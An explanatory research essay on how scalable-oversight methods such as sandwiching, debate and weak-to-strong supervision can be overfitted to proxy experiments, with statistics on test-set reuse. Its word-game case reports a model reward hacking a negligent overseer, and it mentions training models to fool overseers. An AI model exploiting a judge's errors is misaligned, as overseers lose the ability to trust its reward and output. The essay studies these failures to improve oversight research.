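# Overfitting oversight methods to the quirks of experimental proxies

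## Oversight experiments and what it means to overfit them

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on tasks where the supervisor cannot reliably check the output unaided. The supervisor might be a reviewer with thousands of lines of machine-written code to approve, or a mathematician reading a proof too long to follow. Researchers have proposed several methods, most of which use AI systems to help the supervisor. They test these methods on proxies: question sets with known answers, weak models in place of human judges, and gaps in knowledge or ability that the experimenters create on purpose. Researchers overfit a method to its proxies when they adjust it until it does well on them without making it better at supervision. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it learns the quirks of its training data and then does badly on new data. In oversight research,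 the method takes the place of the model, and the "data" include the judge and the rest of the experimental set-up.

Researchers test oversight methods on proxy tasks because they cannot score the real ones. Suppose a laboratory uses a new protocol (the rules by which a supervisor and one or more AI systems interact before the supervisor gives a verdict) to vet research by a system more capable than its staff, and the staff approve the research. To learn whether the protocol worked, someone would have to know whether the research was sound, and a laboratory with such a person would have had little need for the protocol. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this difficulty exists by definition, since the tasks that call for scalable oversight are the ones humans struggle to evaluate.

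Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely put a possibly misaligned system where it could do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Capabilities researchers have an easier job because they can train a model, score it on a benchmark, change the training and repeat. For oversight, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using two kinds of task for which someone knows the answer: tasks that an expert can judge but a non-expert cannot, and research problems whose solutions were published after the model's training data ends.

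### Sandwiching

An experiment that pits non-experts against a task experts can judge is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, worked it out as an experimental design. Their illustration is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one clinician, together with a good deal of outdated research and uninformed social media. The experiment would run like this:

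1. Researchers pick a task that the model can do better than most people but worse than specialists.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable advice out of the model. They may prompt it, retrain it or cross-examine it, using whatever oversight method is under study. They may not ask a clinician or open a medical textbook.
3. They stop when they are convinced that the model now does the task well.
4. Only then do the experts come in. They review the model's behaviour and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision.
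5. The researchers revise the oversight method in the light of the verdict and begin again.

Bowman and colleagues call the non-experts' repeated attempts the inner loop and the researchers' repeated revisions of the method the outer loop. The result of such an experiment is a comparison. For example, *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), which uses the same roles, measures a method by the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

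In practice, researchers often replace the experts with a dataset that has an answer key. They treat its answers as the ground truth and withhold them from the protocol. Often they also replace the non-experts with a weak language model. Experiments with human participants usually take weeks to set up, while a model in the same role can return results within hours. This makes the research much cheaper and lets a team try many variants of a method before settling on one.

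### Debate, consultancy and weak-to-strong supervision

In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge, who then picks an answer. Usually each debater defends a different answer to the same question. In proposer-critic debate, one gives an answer and the other assesses it. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out. A debater assigned the wrong answer has an incentive to find the most persuasive evidence for it. Bowman and colleagues consider this an advantage for experiments, because even a normally helpful model will then mislead the judge with some skill. The full protocol trains the debaters on opposed rewards, though researchers can approximate it by prompting. Experimenters often create an information asymmetry by showing the debaters material that the judge may not see, such as the story a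 question refers to.

In consultancy, a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. This is the usual baseline for debate. If the judge, the questions and the AI's information are the same in both conditions, any difference in the judge's accuracy should come from having a second debater.

Weak-to-strong supervision involves no argument at all. The supervisor is a small model and its supervision consists of labels. EleutherAI, an open research group, describes the procedure that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. Researchers first train the small model on a task and have it label fresh examples, some of them wrongly. They then train a larger model, the student, on those labels. A second copy of the larger model trains on the correct answers and shows how well the student could have done, which is the ceiling. The standard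 score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, and the method has closed half of the gap. A PGR of 1 means that the student did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. As EleutherAI notes, such copying differs from memorising individual examples, because PGR is measured on a separate test set. The student has learned the kinds of mistakes its supervisor makes and repeats them on new questions.

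### Where the fitting happens

Each of these experiments replaces real tasks with a dataset, the human supervisor with a judge or labelling model, and a real difference in ability with a built-in gap. A method can fit the peculiarities of any of these three substitutes. In EleutherAI's version of weak-to-strong supervision, the dataset is a collection of standard language tasks, the supervisor is a model with half a billion parameters, and the gap is between that model and a student with eight billion. In a debate about a short story, the dataset is a set of reading questions, the judge may be a small language model, and the gap exists because the judge has not seen the story.

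The fitting can also take place in different parts of the work:

- In the weights of a trained model. Burns and colleagues found that on some tasks the student starts to lose accuracy towards the end of training while it gets better at predicting its supervisor's labels.
- In the adjustable parts of the protocol, such as the wording of prompts, the number of turns, word limits, or the formula that turns a verdict into a reward.
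- In the researchers' choices of dataset, baseline and participants, and in their decision to stop revising.

The last of these is easy to overlook, because researchers can use the ground truth even when no model in the experiment has access to it. EleutherAI used held-out weak labels, not the correct answers, to decide when to stop training each student. But anyone who compares several training methods by their PGR and keeps the best has used the correct answers to choose a method. The researcher may also be an AI system. Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, AI agents that propose and test methods on their own, reached a PGR of 0.97 on a task where two people had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning.

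Adjustments of this kind are often unavoidable. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, a project that tested oversight protocols on a word game, needed a rule for turning an overseer's yes or no into a numerical reward. The obvious rule produced models that played far too cautiously. The rule that eventually worked scales exponentially with how ambitious the model's move is, and the software readjusts it for every batch of training data. This shows how much of a working protocol can come from getting one particular experiment to run, though nothing suggests that the rule is a bad one.

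### The failure and two others close to it

Researchers overfit an oversight method when they select or tune it on features that the proxy has and the target lacks.

In a hypothetical example, a team runs debates on reading-comprehension questions and tries twenty sets of instructions for the judge. The best-performing set tells the judge to side with the debater who quotes the text more. This works because the question writers built each question around a passage that states the answer. A dispute over whether an experiment supports its conclusion has no such passage, so the instruction would be useless or harmful there. The team did not cheat, and testing on new questions from the same dataset would not expose the problem, because those questions were written in the same way.

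A proxy can also be a poor analogy for the real problem, and then its results are misleading even for a method that nobody tuned. Bowman and colleagues tested a deliberately trivial method, in which people simply chatted with an AI assistant, and gave reasons why its success might not carry over. One was that the experiment was designed around multiple-choice questions. These are fairly common on the web, so the model had in effect trained on that kind of task, whereas oversight matters most on tasks unlike those in training.

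Bowkis and colleagues discuss training AI agents on easier substitute tasks, an approach which assumes, among other things, that performance on the substitute reliably indicates performance on the true task. Oversight experiments make a similar assumption, that a method's performance on the proxy reliably indicates its performance on the real task. If the proxy is a poor analogy, this assumption is false from the start. With overfitting, it may be roughly true of methods in general but false for the one that came top of a long search, because the search also selects for whatever raises only the proxy score. A second, similar dataset can help tell the two problems apart, because an overfitted method should lose some of its lead there. A poor analogy can go undetected, since the new dataset may differ from the real task in the same way.

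In reward hacking, a model learns during training to produce outputs that raise its reward without doing the task. This can happen without any researcher choosing it. It is called judge hacking when the reward is a judge's approval and the model earns it by exploiting the judge's systematic errors.

The word game shows how both problems can lead researchers to overfit. A language model gives a clue meant to lead its partner to as many good words as possible. The partner, a fixed program, guesses words in order of their similarity to the clue and stops at the first bad one. The true score is the number of good words guessed. A simulated overseer estimates that score, and its estimate is the model's reward. With a flawless overseer, the trained model's true score and the overseer's estimate were both 3.29. With a "negligent" overseer, programmed to ignore two of the four bad words, the model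 learned to hack its reward, and the estimate rose to 4.22 while the true score fell to 2.78.

*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* then compared ways of helping the overseer. In the game's form of consultancy, the model lists the words its clue is aimed at and the overseer decides whether the partner will guess them all. In the critique protocol, a second model also names bad words that the partner might guess first, and the overseer only has to check those objections. The project ran each protocol with the negligent overseer and with a "biased" one, which looks at every bad word but underrates the danger of two of them. The true scores were:

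| Protocol | Negligent overseer | Biased overseer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overseer alone | 2.78 | 2.69 |
| Consultancy | 2.70 | 2.76 |
| Critiques | 2.95 | 2.60 |

A team that could experiment only with the negligent overseer would see the reward hacking, look for a protocol that stops it, and settle on critiques. Critiques fully compensate for negligence because the second model does the checking that the overseer skips. But if real supervisors are biased instead, the team would have picked the protocol with the lowest score of the three, because it chose a protocol to correct the simulated overseer's flaw rather than theirs.

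The differences in the table are small and each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact order in the right-hand column is only weak evidence. When the project also rewarded the model for fooling the overseer, critiques scored 2.87 and consultancy 2.35 with the negligent overseer, but the scores were almost equal with the biased one, at 2.40 and 2.38. With or without this reward, the advantage of critiques depends on which flaw the overseer has. The project recommends that anyone who expects a sandwiching result to generalise should explain how the technique makes up for the overseer's weakness and why the same mechanism would work in deployment.

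### What the original proposal required

In a 2021 proposal, Cotra set the opposite ideal, that techniques should be scalable and domain-general. They should not rely on the researchers' understanding of a subject in a way that would fail in other subjects, and they should not need much more human effort if the model became ten or a hundred times larger. Cotra contrasted this with commercial work, where a hack that exploits knowledge of one domain is often sensible. In reply to a comment, Cotra also endorsed a stricter condition, that training should involve neither the experts nor any data from them, and regretted not having stressed it more.

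These conditions support extending the experiment's result to models that surpass human experts. If the same aids let non-experts match experts in several fields, at several levels of ability, and without borrowing any expertise, there is no particular reason to expect them to stop working when a model becomes slightly better than the best human. This argument is modest and offers little evidence about models far beyond human ability. It also depends on the aids being general, so the success of a method tuned to one field doesn't support it.

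In Bowman and colleagues' design, the non-experts may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written. The eventual aim is a technique that lets people do the work of the inner loop correctly "on the first attempt", without feedback from the outer loop, across a wide range of tasks and with increasingly capable models. The requirement to work without outer-loop feedback bears most directly on overfitting. The experts are kept out of the inner loop, but the researchers see their verdict in every round of the outer loop, and each revision made in response adds a little of the experts' knowledge to the method. This may hardly matter after a handful of revisions, but after several hundred it may account for a good part of the method's score.

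In their own first experiment, they openly relaxed the design. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level, and from QuALITY, which asks about stories of some 5,000 words. A five-minute limit kept participants from reading the stories in full. People working alone averaged 57% on MMLU and 49% on QuALITY, and the model's best results were 66% and 67%. People working with the model averaged 75% and 77%.

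Two other decisions meant that the ground truth could influence the experiment. The interface showed participants the correct answer after each question, so they could see which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues looked for a learning effect and found little, with accuracy rising by an average of 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work. They also excluded one of the five participants on each task, because those two did far better unaided than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beat the model. Including them would have closed the gap that the experiment required. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that the exclusions made it harder to observe cases where the model's help fails.

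Researchers consult a development set while they design a method, and a final test set only once, after the design is fixed. Because Bowman and colleagues had done a lot of piloting and had talked at length with their participants, they took the precaution of drawing all their questions from the two datasets' validation portions, which are meant for development, and left the test portions unread.

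## How choosing the best of many variants inflates a result

A team that tries many versions of a protocol and reports the best one will usually report too high a score, even if nobody does anything wrong. Scores depend partly on which questions happen to be in the test, and the top-scoring version has probably had good luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the general rule that if researchers keep reusing a test set and pick the model with the smallest error on it, that error understates the model's true error, sometimes by a lot.

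### The size of the effect

Suppose a team compares k variants that are all equally good, each with a true accuracy of p, on n test questions. The standard error of a measured accuracy is s = √(p(1 − p)/n). Unless n is tiny, the score of variant number i is close to

score_i = p + s·Z_i

where Z_i is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Assume for now that the draws are independent. The top score belongs to the variant with the largest draw, so on average

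best score = p + s·m_k

where m_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. The excess, s·m_k, is pure luck.

Suppose again that the weak supervisor in a weak-to-strong experiment scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. The team tries 50 training methods, and the student's true accuracy is 60% with every one. With 200 test questions, the standard error s is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of the 50 methods will appear to gain 7.8 points on average. Since the whole gap is 20 points, that is a PGR of 0.39, although the true PGR is 0. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 1.5 points, the apparent gain to 3.5 points and the apparent PGR to 0.17.

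The same formula gives the apparent gain, in percentage points, for other numbers of useless variants:

| Variants tried | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 7.8 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 5.0 | 1.6 |

The number of questions matters more than the number of variants. Increasing the variants from 50 to 1,000 raises the apparent gain by less than half, while cutting the questions from 1,000 to 200 more than doubles it. With 200 questions, a team can find a spurious gain of 4 points after trying only five variants.

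Independence is too pessimistic an assumption. The variants usually answer the same questions, often with the same underlying model, so an easy batch of questions lifts all of them together. If the errors of any two variants have correlation r, each draw splits into a shared part and a private part:

Z_i = √r·C + √(1 − r)·U_i

C is the same for every variant, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and it averages zero. The expected excess therefore comes only from the private parts and is s·√(1 − r)·m_k. In the example with 200 questions, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the excess from 7.8 points to 5.5, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 2.5, or a PGR of 0.12. Two wordings of a judge's instructions may well produce the same verdict on nearly every question, which makes r high. I expect r to be lower for separately trained models, or for protocols judged by different people.

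If the variants really do differ in accuracy, part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the standard error is still 3.5. The best of 50 will then score about 9 points above the average variant, but only a quarter of that lead (2²/(2² + 3.5²)) is real. Picking the top scorer is still a sensible way to choose a method, but it is a mistake to report the score used to pick it, because testing the method on a fresh set of questions would give an unbiased score.

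### When each variant depends on the last

So far the team has fixed all its variants before seeing any score, so a large test set is enough protection. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound, under which the chance that any of k scores on n test examples is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). The error grows only as √(log k/n). *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes this error as a minor concern because test sets in machine learning typically hold at least ten thousand examples. For 50 variants at 95% confidence, the bound is 1.9 points with 10,000 questions and 13.8 points with 200.

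Researchers seldom work this way. In the outer loop of a sandwiching experiment, they learn a little about the particular test set from each score and use it to design the next variant. Each new variant then depends on the test set, so the bound above does not apply. Statisticians call this practice adaptive data analysis.

Blum and Hardt show how large the inflation can get with an attack on a test of n yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k answer sheets filled in at random, keeps those that score at least half, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. The kept sheets lean slightly towards the right answers, and the vote adds up these leanings. With 200 questions and 200 sheets, the best single sheet would score about 60% and the majority vote about 71%, though the vote would still get 50% on new questions. The inflation grows as √(k/n), much faster than when the attacker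 just picks the best sheet.

Choosing variants by their held-out scores can inflate the final result even when nobody is attacking the method. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones. Each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could truly beat 50%. The analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out set. An oversight researcher would do much the same by testing instructions for the judge one at a time on held-out questions and putting every instruction that raised accuracy into the final prompt. The prompt's score on those questions would then overstate its accuracy, because the same questions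 were used to choose the instructions.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Dwork and colleagues propose to put a program between the researchers and the held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, leaves the researchers free to do what they like with the training set, which in an oversight study would be the development set. It handles the held-out set as follows:

1. The organisers set a tolerance T, a noise level and a budget B.
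2. A researcher submits a variant, and the program computes its score on both sets.
3. If the two scores differ by less than T plus a little random noise, the program returns the development score. The researcher learns only that it roughly held up.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with noise added, and subtracts one from B.
5. When B reaches zero, the program stops answering.

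The technique of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much an answer can reveal about any single record. It guarantees that, with high probability, however the researchers pick their variants, every answer lies within a chosen distance of the truth until they use up the budget. The number of variants can be exponential in the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them overfit the development set.

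Taken literally, the constants in the proof would require about five million held-out examples to answer 50 queries to within 5 points at 95% confidence, even with the smallest possible budget. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use. In their simulation, they ran a looser version with a tolerance of 4 points on the 10,000 examples, and it prevented the overfitting.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder asks for less. They designed it for competitions, where the organisers only need to know how good the best entry so far is:

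1. The organisers choose a step size η.
2. An entrant submits a model, and the program computes its error on the hidden test set.
3. If the error is lower than the best so far by more than η, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, as the new best.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old best again.

An entrant whose model fails to improve on the record learns only that it failed. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, the record can fall only about 1/η times, where η is the step size, so the full history of feedback can be described briefly and can reveal little about the test set. With k submissions, n test examples and a suitable step size, the published record stays within a constant multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of its true value, whatever strategy the entrants use. No mechanism can guarantee an error smaller than about √((log k)/n).

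The Ladder's drawbacks are that it gives no estimate for entries that don't set a record and hides any improvement smaller than its step. Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the step automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the record holder. Under an attack on 4,000 labels, this version showed only a small bias, while an ordinary leaderboard showed a large one. On 1,785 real competition submissions, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

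### How much overfitting happens in practice

Machine-learning researchers have reused the same test sets for years without any such protection, yet those who checked for inflated scores found little inflation. This seems puzzling given the last result.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but a decade of overfitting does not seem to be the cause. Overfitting should have hurt later models most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, yet they lost less than earlier models. Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.11 on the new ImageNet set. The ranking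 of the models hardly changed.

Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to small differences in how people had selected the images. When they rebuilt the ImageNet set from the images that annotators agreed on most, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original. They could not rule out a roughly constant penalty across all models, because the new images did not come from exactly the same distribution as the old ones.

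Competitions on the platform Kaggle avoid that difficulty. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which entrants can query throughout, and a private part that determines the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues report in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019) that scores on the two parts were close in most of 120 competitions, one of which had over 35,000 submissions. Where they saw possible overfitting among the top entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

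There are three current explanations. Researchers may follow the Ladder without knowing it, if they respond only to clear improvements on the previous best. The models may also be so similar that selecting among them has little effect, which corresponds to a high r in the formula above. The third explanation is that successful strategies are simple. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested it with AI research agents on eight datasets, including language modelling and reward modelling. Over up to several hundred attempts per task, the agents' validation scores stayed close to their scores on data they never saw. A fresh agent could usually match a result from a description of 32 tokens (a few dozen words at most), which is too short to capture many quirks of a validation set. Agents that learned only whether each attempt beat the previous best did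 as well as agents that saw full scores.

The result depended on hiding the validation examples themselves from the agents. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents those examples and told them to maximise the score no matter what, the validation score was over 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing the best of 30 settings on a validation set with choosing it on the test set. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a language task with only about 4,000 examples. Both methods led to the same setting in nearly half of the runs on CIFAR-10, but in only about one in eight on MRPC. The settings were drawn at random, so these results are evidence about selection but offer little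 evidence about adaptive revision. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which reanalysed earlier tuning experiments, found no harm from over-tuning in about 60% of runs.

A recent result on language-model benchmarks points the other way. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) note that the Ladder argument assumes a single ranking. If a benchmark reports many criteria, many more entries can be the best at something, and each gives its developer new information. They prove that the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k. They also attacked four multi-task benchmarks with thousands of artificial submissions. At the 90th percentile of trials, the gap between the reused and held-out scores averaged 8.4 points with feedback on separate tasks, against 4.1 points when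 the attacker saw only new overall records. They leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

### Whether the reassurance carries over to oversight

Most of the reassuring evidence comes from large test sets. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, and Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of at least 5,000. The effect of luck scales with 1/√n, so it is about seven times larger with 200 questions than with 10,000. A negligible one-point effect on Kaggle would correspond to about seven points in a 200-question oversight study.

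The formal guarantees also weaken with fewer examples. For agents that receive one-bit feedback and make 50 attempts with at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues derive an error margin of 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the last, given 5,000 examples. With 200 examples, the same formula gives margins of 11.9 and 23.5 points, too wide to certify any plausible improvement.

The number of questions in a study can also overstate how much independent evidence it provides. Roelofs and colleagues treated a few competitions as outliers because of large gaps between their public and private scores. One had about 4,000 test examples, but they came from seven people. Another competition on their list had 209 examples in each of its public and private parts. These gaps don't prove adaptive overfitting, since a small split can be unrepresentative by chance, but such competitions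 resemble oversight experiments more than the typical Kaggle contest does. Bowman and colleagues, for example, had five participants per task. If 200 reading questions come in groups of ten per story, and a variant's errors within a story have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 questions carry as much information as about 105 independent ones. The apparent gain from choosing the best of 50 useless variants then rises from 7.8 points to 10.7.

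Rankings survive reuse when the differences between models are large compared with the noise. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested scored between 21% and 83% on the original images. In the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, the only pair that swapped ranks on MRPC differed by 0.3 points, while repeated runs of the same model varied by over a point. Oversight researchers often want to know whether one protocol beats another by a few points, so their comparisons are more like the MRPC pair.

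For the same reason, they would find it hard to follow the Ladder. With 200 questions, accuracies near 60% and a correlation of 0.5, one standard error of the difference between two variants is about 3.5 points. A variant that is no better than its rival will still beat it by more than that about 15% of the time. If they required a difference of two standard errors instead, they would miss most real improvements of the size at stake. Researchers who also break their results down by dataset, judge and question type have several notions of "best" to respond to, as in the setting that Allouah and Duchi studied.

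Having few competing teams helps because they make fewer queries in total. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant holds. Automated researchers with unlimited submissions would remove the advantage of having few teams. But a small field also has fewer outsiders to rerun a winning protocol on questions its designers never saw, and no organiser keeps a private split.

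The argument from similarity carries over best. Fifty wordings of one prompt, given to one model judge on the same transcripts, may agree so often that selection adds only a point or two. A team can check this by computing r from its own answers to each question. Model judges are also cheap enough that many teams could afford thousands of questions, close to the conditions of the Kaggle study. Teams using human judges can rarely do this. Bowman and colleagues measured gains of 9 and 10 points over the model alone. They tested a single simple method, so selection had little to inflate, but a team that had picked the best of 50 variants on 200 questions could have got most of such a gain by luck.

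Even a very large test set protects only against chance in which questions were drawn from a single source. Recht and colleagues built a new ImageNet test set by closely following the original procedure, and accuracy still fell by 11 points or more. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that such shifts between datasets are a more pressing problem than the reuse of test sets.

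## Tricks that exploit one dataset

Researchers have tried the same few weak-to-strong supervision methods on dozens of tasks, and the results show how much a method's success can depend on a single dataset.

### Improvements that helped on some tasks only

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used 22 standard language datasets, chess puzzles that ask for the best move, and reward modelling for ChatGPT, where a model predicts which of two replies a person preferred. The students came from the GPT-4 family, and the weakest supervisors were roughly as capable as GPT-2. A student that simply trained on the weak labels nearly always beat its supervisor, but by very different margins. On the language datasets, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. In chess, PGR ranged from about 0 with the smallest supervisors to over 0.4 when supervisor and student were close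 in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 0.1.

Burns and colleagues then looked for improvements. The most successful was an auxiliary confidence loss. Ordinary training penalises the student for departing from the weak label, even when the label is wrong. The confidence loss adds a penalty for departing from the student's own current answer, rounded to a definite yes or no:

loss = (1 − α)·CE(student, weak label) + α·CE(student, student's rounded answer)

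CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard measure of how far a predicted probability is from its target. The weight α rises early in training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. A confident student can therefore keep its answer when the supervisor's label differs.

They also tried bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the largest. In generative fine-tuning, the student first learns to predict the text of the conversations, without the human preferences. The PGR figures for language tasks in this table are medians for the smallest supervisor and the largest student:

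| Method | Language tasks | Chess | Reward modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training on weak labels | about 0.25 | 0 to 0.4, lower for larger gaps | about 0.1 |
| Confidence loss | nearly 0.8 | unsuited to tasks with many possible answers | no success |
| Bootstrapping | small gain | clear gain, especially for large students | no gain |
| Generative fine-tuning | untried | untried | gain of 0.1 to 0.2 |

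Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods works consistently in all settings. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), an announcement of the same work, gives ChatGPT preference data as its example of a setting where the confidence loss fails.

Luck in choosing among variants probably doesn't explain the result on language tasks. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods only on smaller models and eight of the datasets, and held out the full GPT-4 model and most of the other datasets. The confidence loss still helped on most of the 22 datasets.

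But Burns and colleagues had prepared all 22 datasets the same way, turning each into yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer. The confidence loss uses this balance by setting the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of each batch of examples counts as a yes. If 95% of the true answers were yes, the same rule would push the student towards a wrong answer on at least 45% of the examples. Burns and colleagues point out that researchers could adjust the cut-off using the weak labels, and on most datasets the balancing made little difference. Still, related confidence losses did badly in their trials when the data were highly unbalanced. Testing on the held-out datasets could not reveal this weakness, because they were balanced too.

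The confidence loss also works much better when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict. To test this, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer, so the student could easily copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, and from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training.

EleutherAI repeated the comparison with smaller open models on 21 datasets, after dropping four on which every model was nearly perfect. Students trained on the weak labels without any modifications outperformed their weak supervisors on all 21. The group then tried about ten modifications. It retrained students on their own improved labels, changed the loss in three ways, and used probes (simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity) to filter or replace the weak labels. Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping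 consistently.

The evidence that the confidence loss helps is weak. It did better than the standard loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen only about 1% of the time if each were equally likely to do better. But this count doesn't measure the size of the differences. A t-test of the average effect gave p = 0.135, and a test based on ranked differences gave p = 0.079, so the confidence loss probably did worse on the other five datasets by more than its typical gain. It was also the best of about ten attempts.

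These results are consistent with those of Burns and colleagues, who found little benefit from the confidence loss at these model sizes. The results varied strongly between datasets. Probes did badly on many datasets but beat the trained student on a few, so a team that had worked with only one of those few would have had promising results to report.

### A search by AI agents

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, handed the problem to Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, in this case nine AI agents running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The agents looked for ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion. The two differ widely in ability, but both are small enough for a training run to take less than two hours. Wen and colleagues built three testbeds, each with two test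 sets:

| Testbed | Task | Training and in-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | Pick the better of two replies | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths | Judge whether a solution is correct | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from AIME, a competition, 2024 and 2025 |
| Code | Judge whether a program is correct | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

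They also removed patterns they thought a model might exploit. On the coding testbed, they balanced correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty would not predict whether a program was correct. They took the programs from various language models to avoid a bias towards any one model's style.

The two people spent their week tuning four existing methods on the chat testbed and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They shared findings and code, and each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. Agents without such suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached almost three times the human score.

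The correct labels stayed outside the agents' workspaces, but an agent could submit predictions to a server as often as it liked and receive a PGR each time. The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 therefore reflects much more searching as well as better ideas. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions had effectively turned their test set into a validation set, so 0.97 is not a score on untouched data.

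### What the best methods relied on

The most successful method that Wen and colleagues describe in detail had a PGR of 0.93. It builds on contrast-consistent search (CCS), a technique that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, without using any labels. On the chat testbed it works like this:

1. The strong model reads each pair of replies in both orders. A probe trains on its internal activity until the probe's answers are confident and reverse when the order does. The program trains a probe for each layer of the model and keeps the one that best meets these conditions.
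2. The probe sorts the pairs into two groups, but nothing so far shows which group is which. The program chooses the reading that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.
3. The program gives a training example a high weight if the probe and the weak label agree on it, and a very low weight if they disagree.
4. The student trains for one pass on a sample that favours the examples with high weights.
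5. The program makes small random changes to the student's adjustable parameters and moves them in whichever direction makes the student's answers more confident and more consistent between the two orders. It measures this on 200 training examples without labels.
6. The final answer is an average over 16 students with different random seeds, leaving out the most extreme 15% at each end.

The score in step 5 is an average, over the 200 examples, of

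(1 − |p − (1 − p′)|) · |2p − 1|

where p is the student's probability that the first reply listed is better, and p′ is the same probability after the replies have changed places. If p is 0.9 and p′ is 0.1, the student prefers the same reply both times and the score is 0.8. If both are 0.9, the student merely favours whatever comes first, and the score drops to 0.16.

This formula doesn't measure the quality of the replies. A student that always chose the longer reply with full confidence would score a perfect 1, because length doesn't depend on the order of the replies. The method therefore works only if quality is the difference the strong model picks out most readily and consistently, or if the weak labels are good enough to steer it toward quality.

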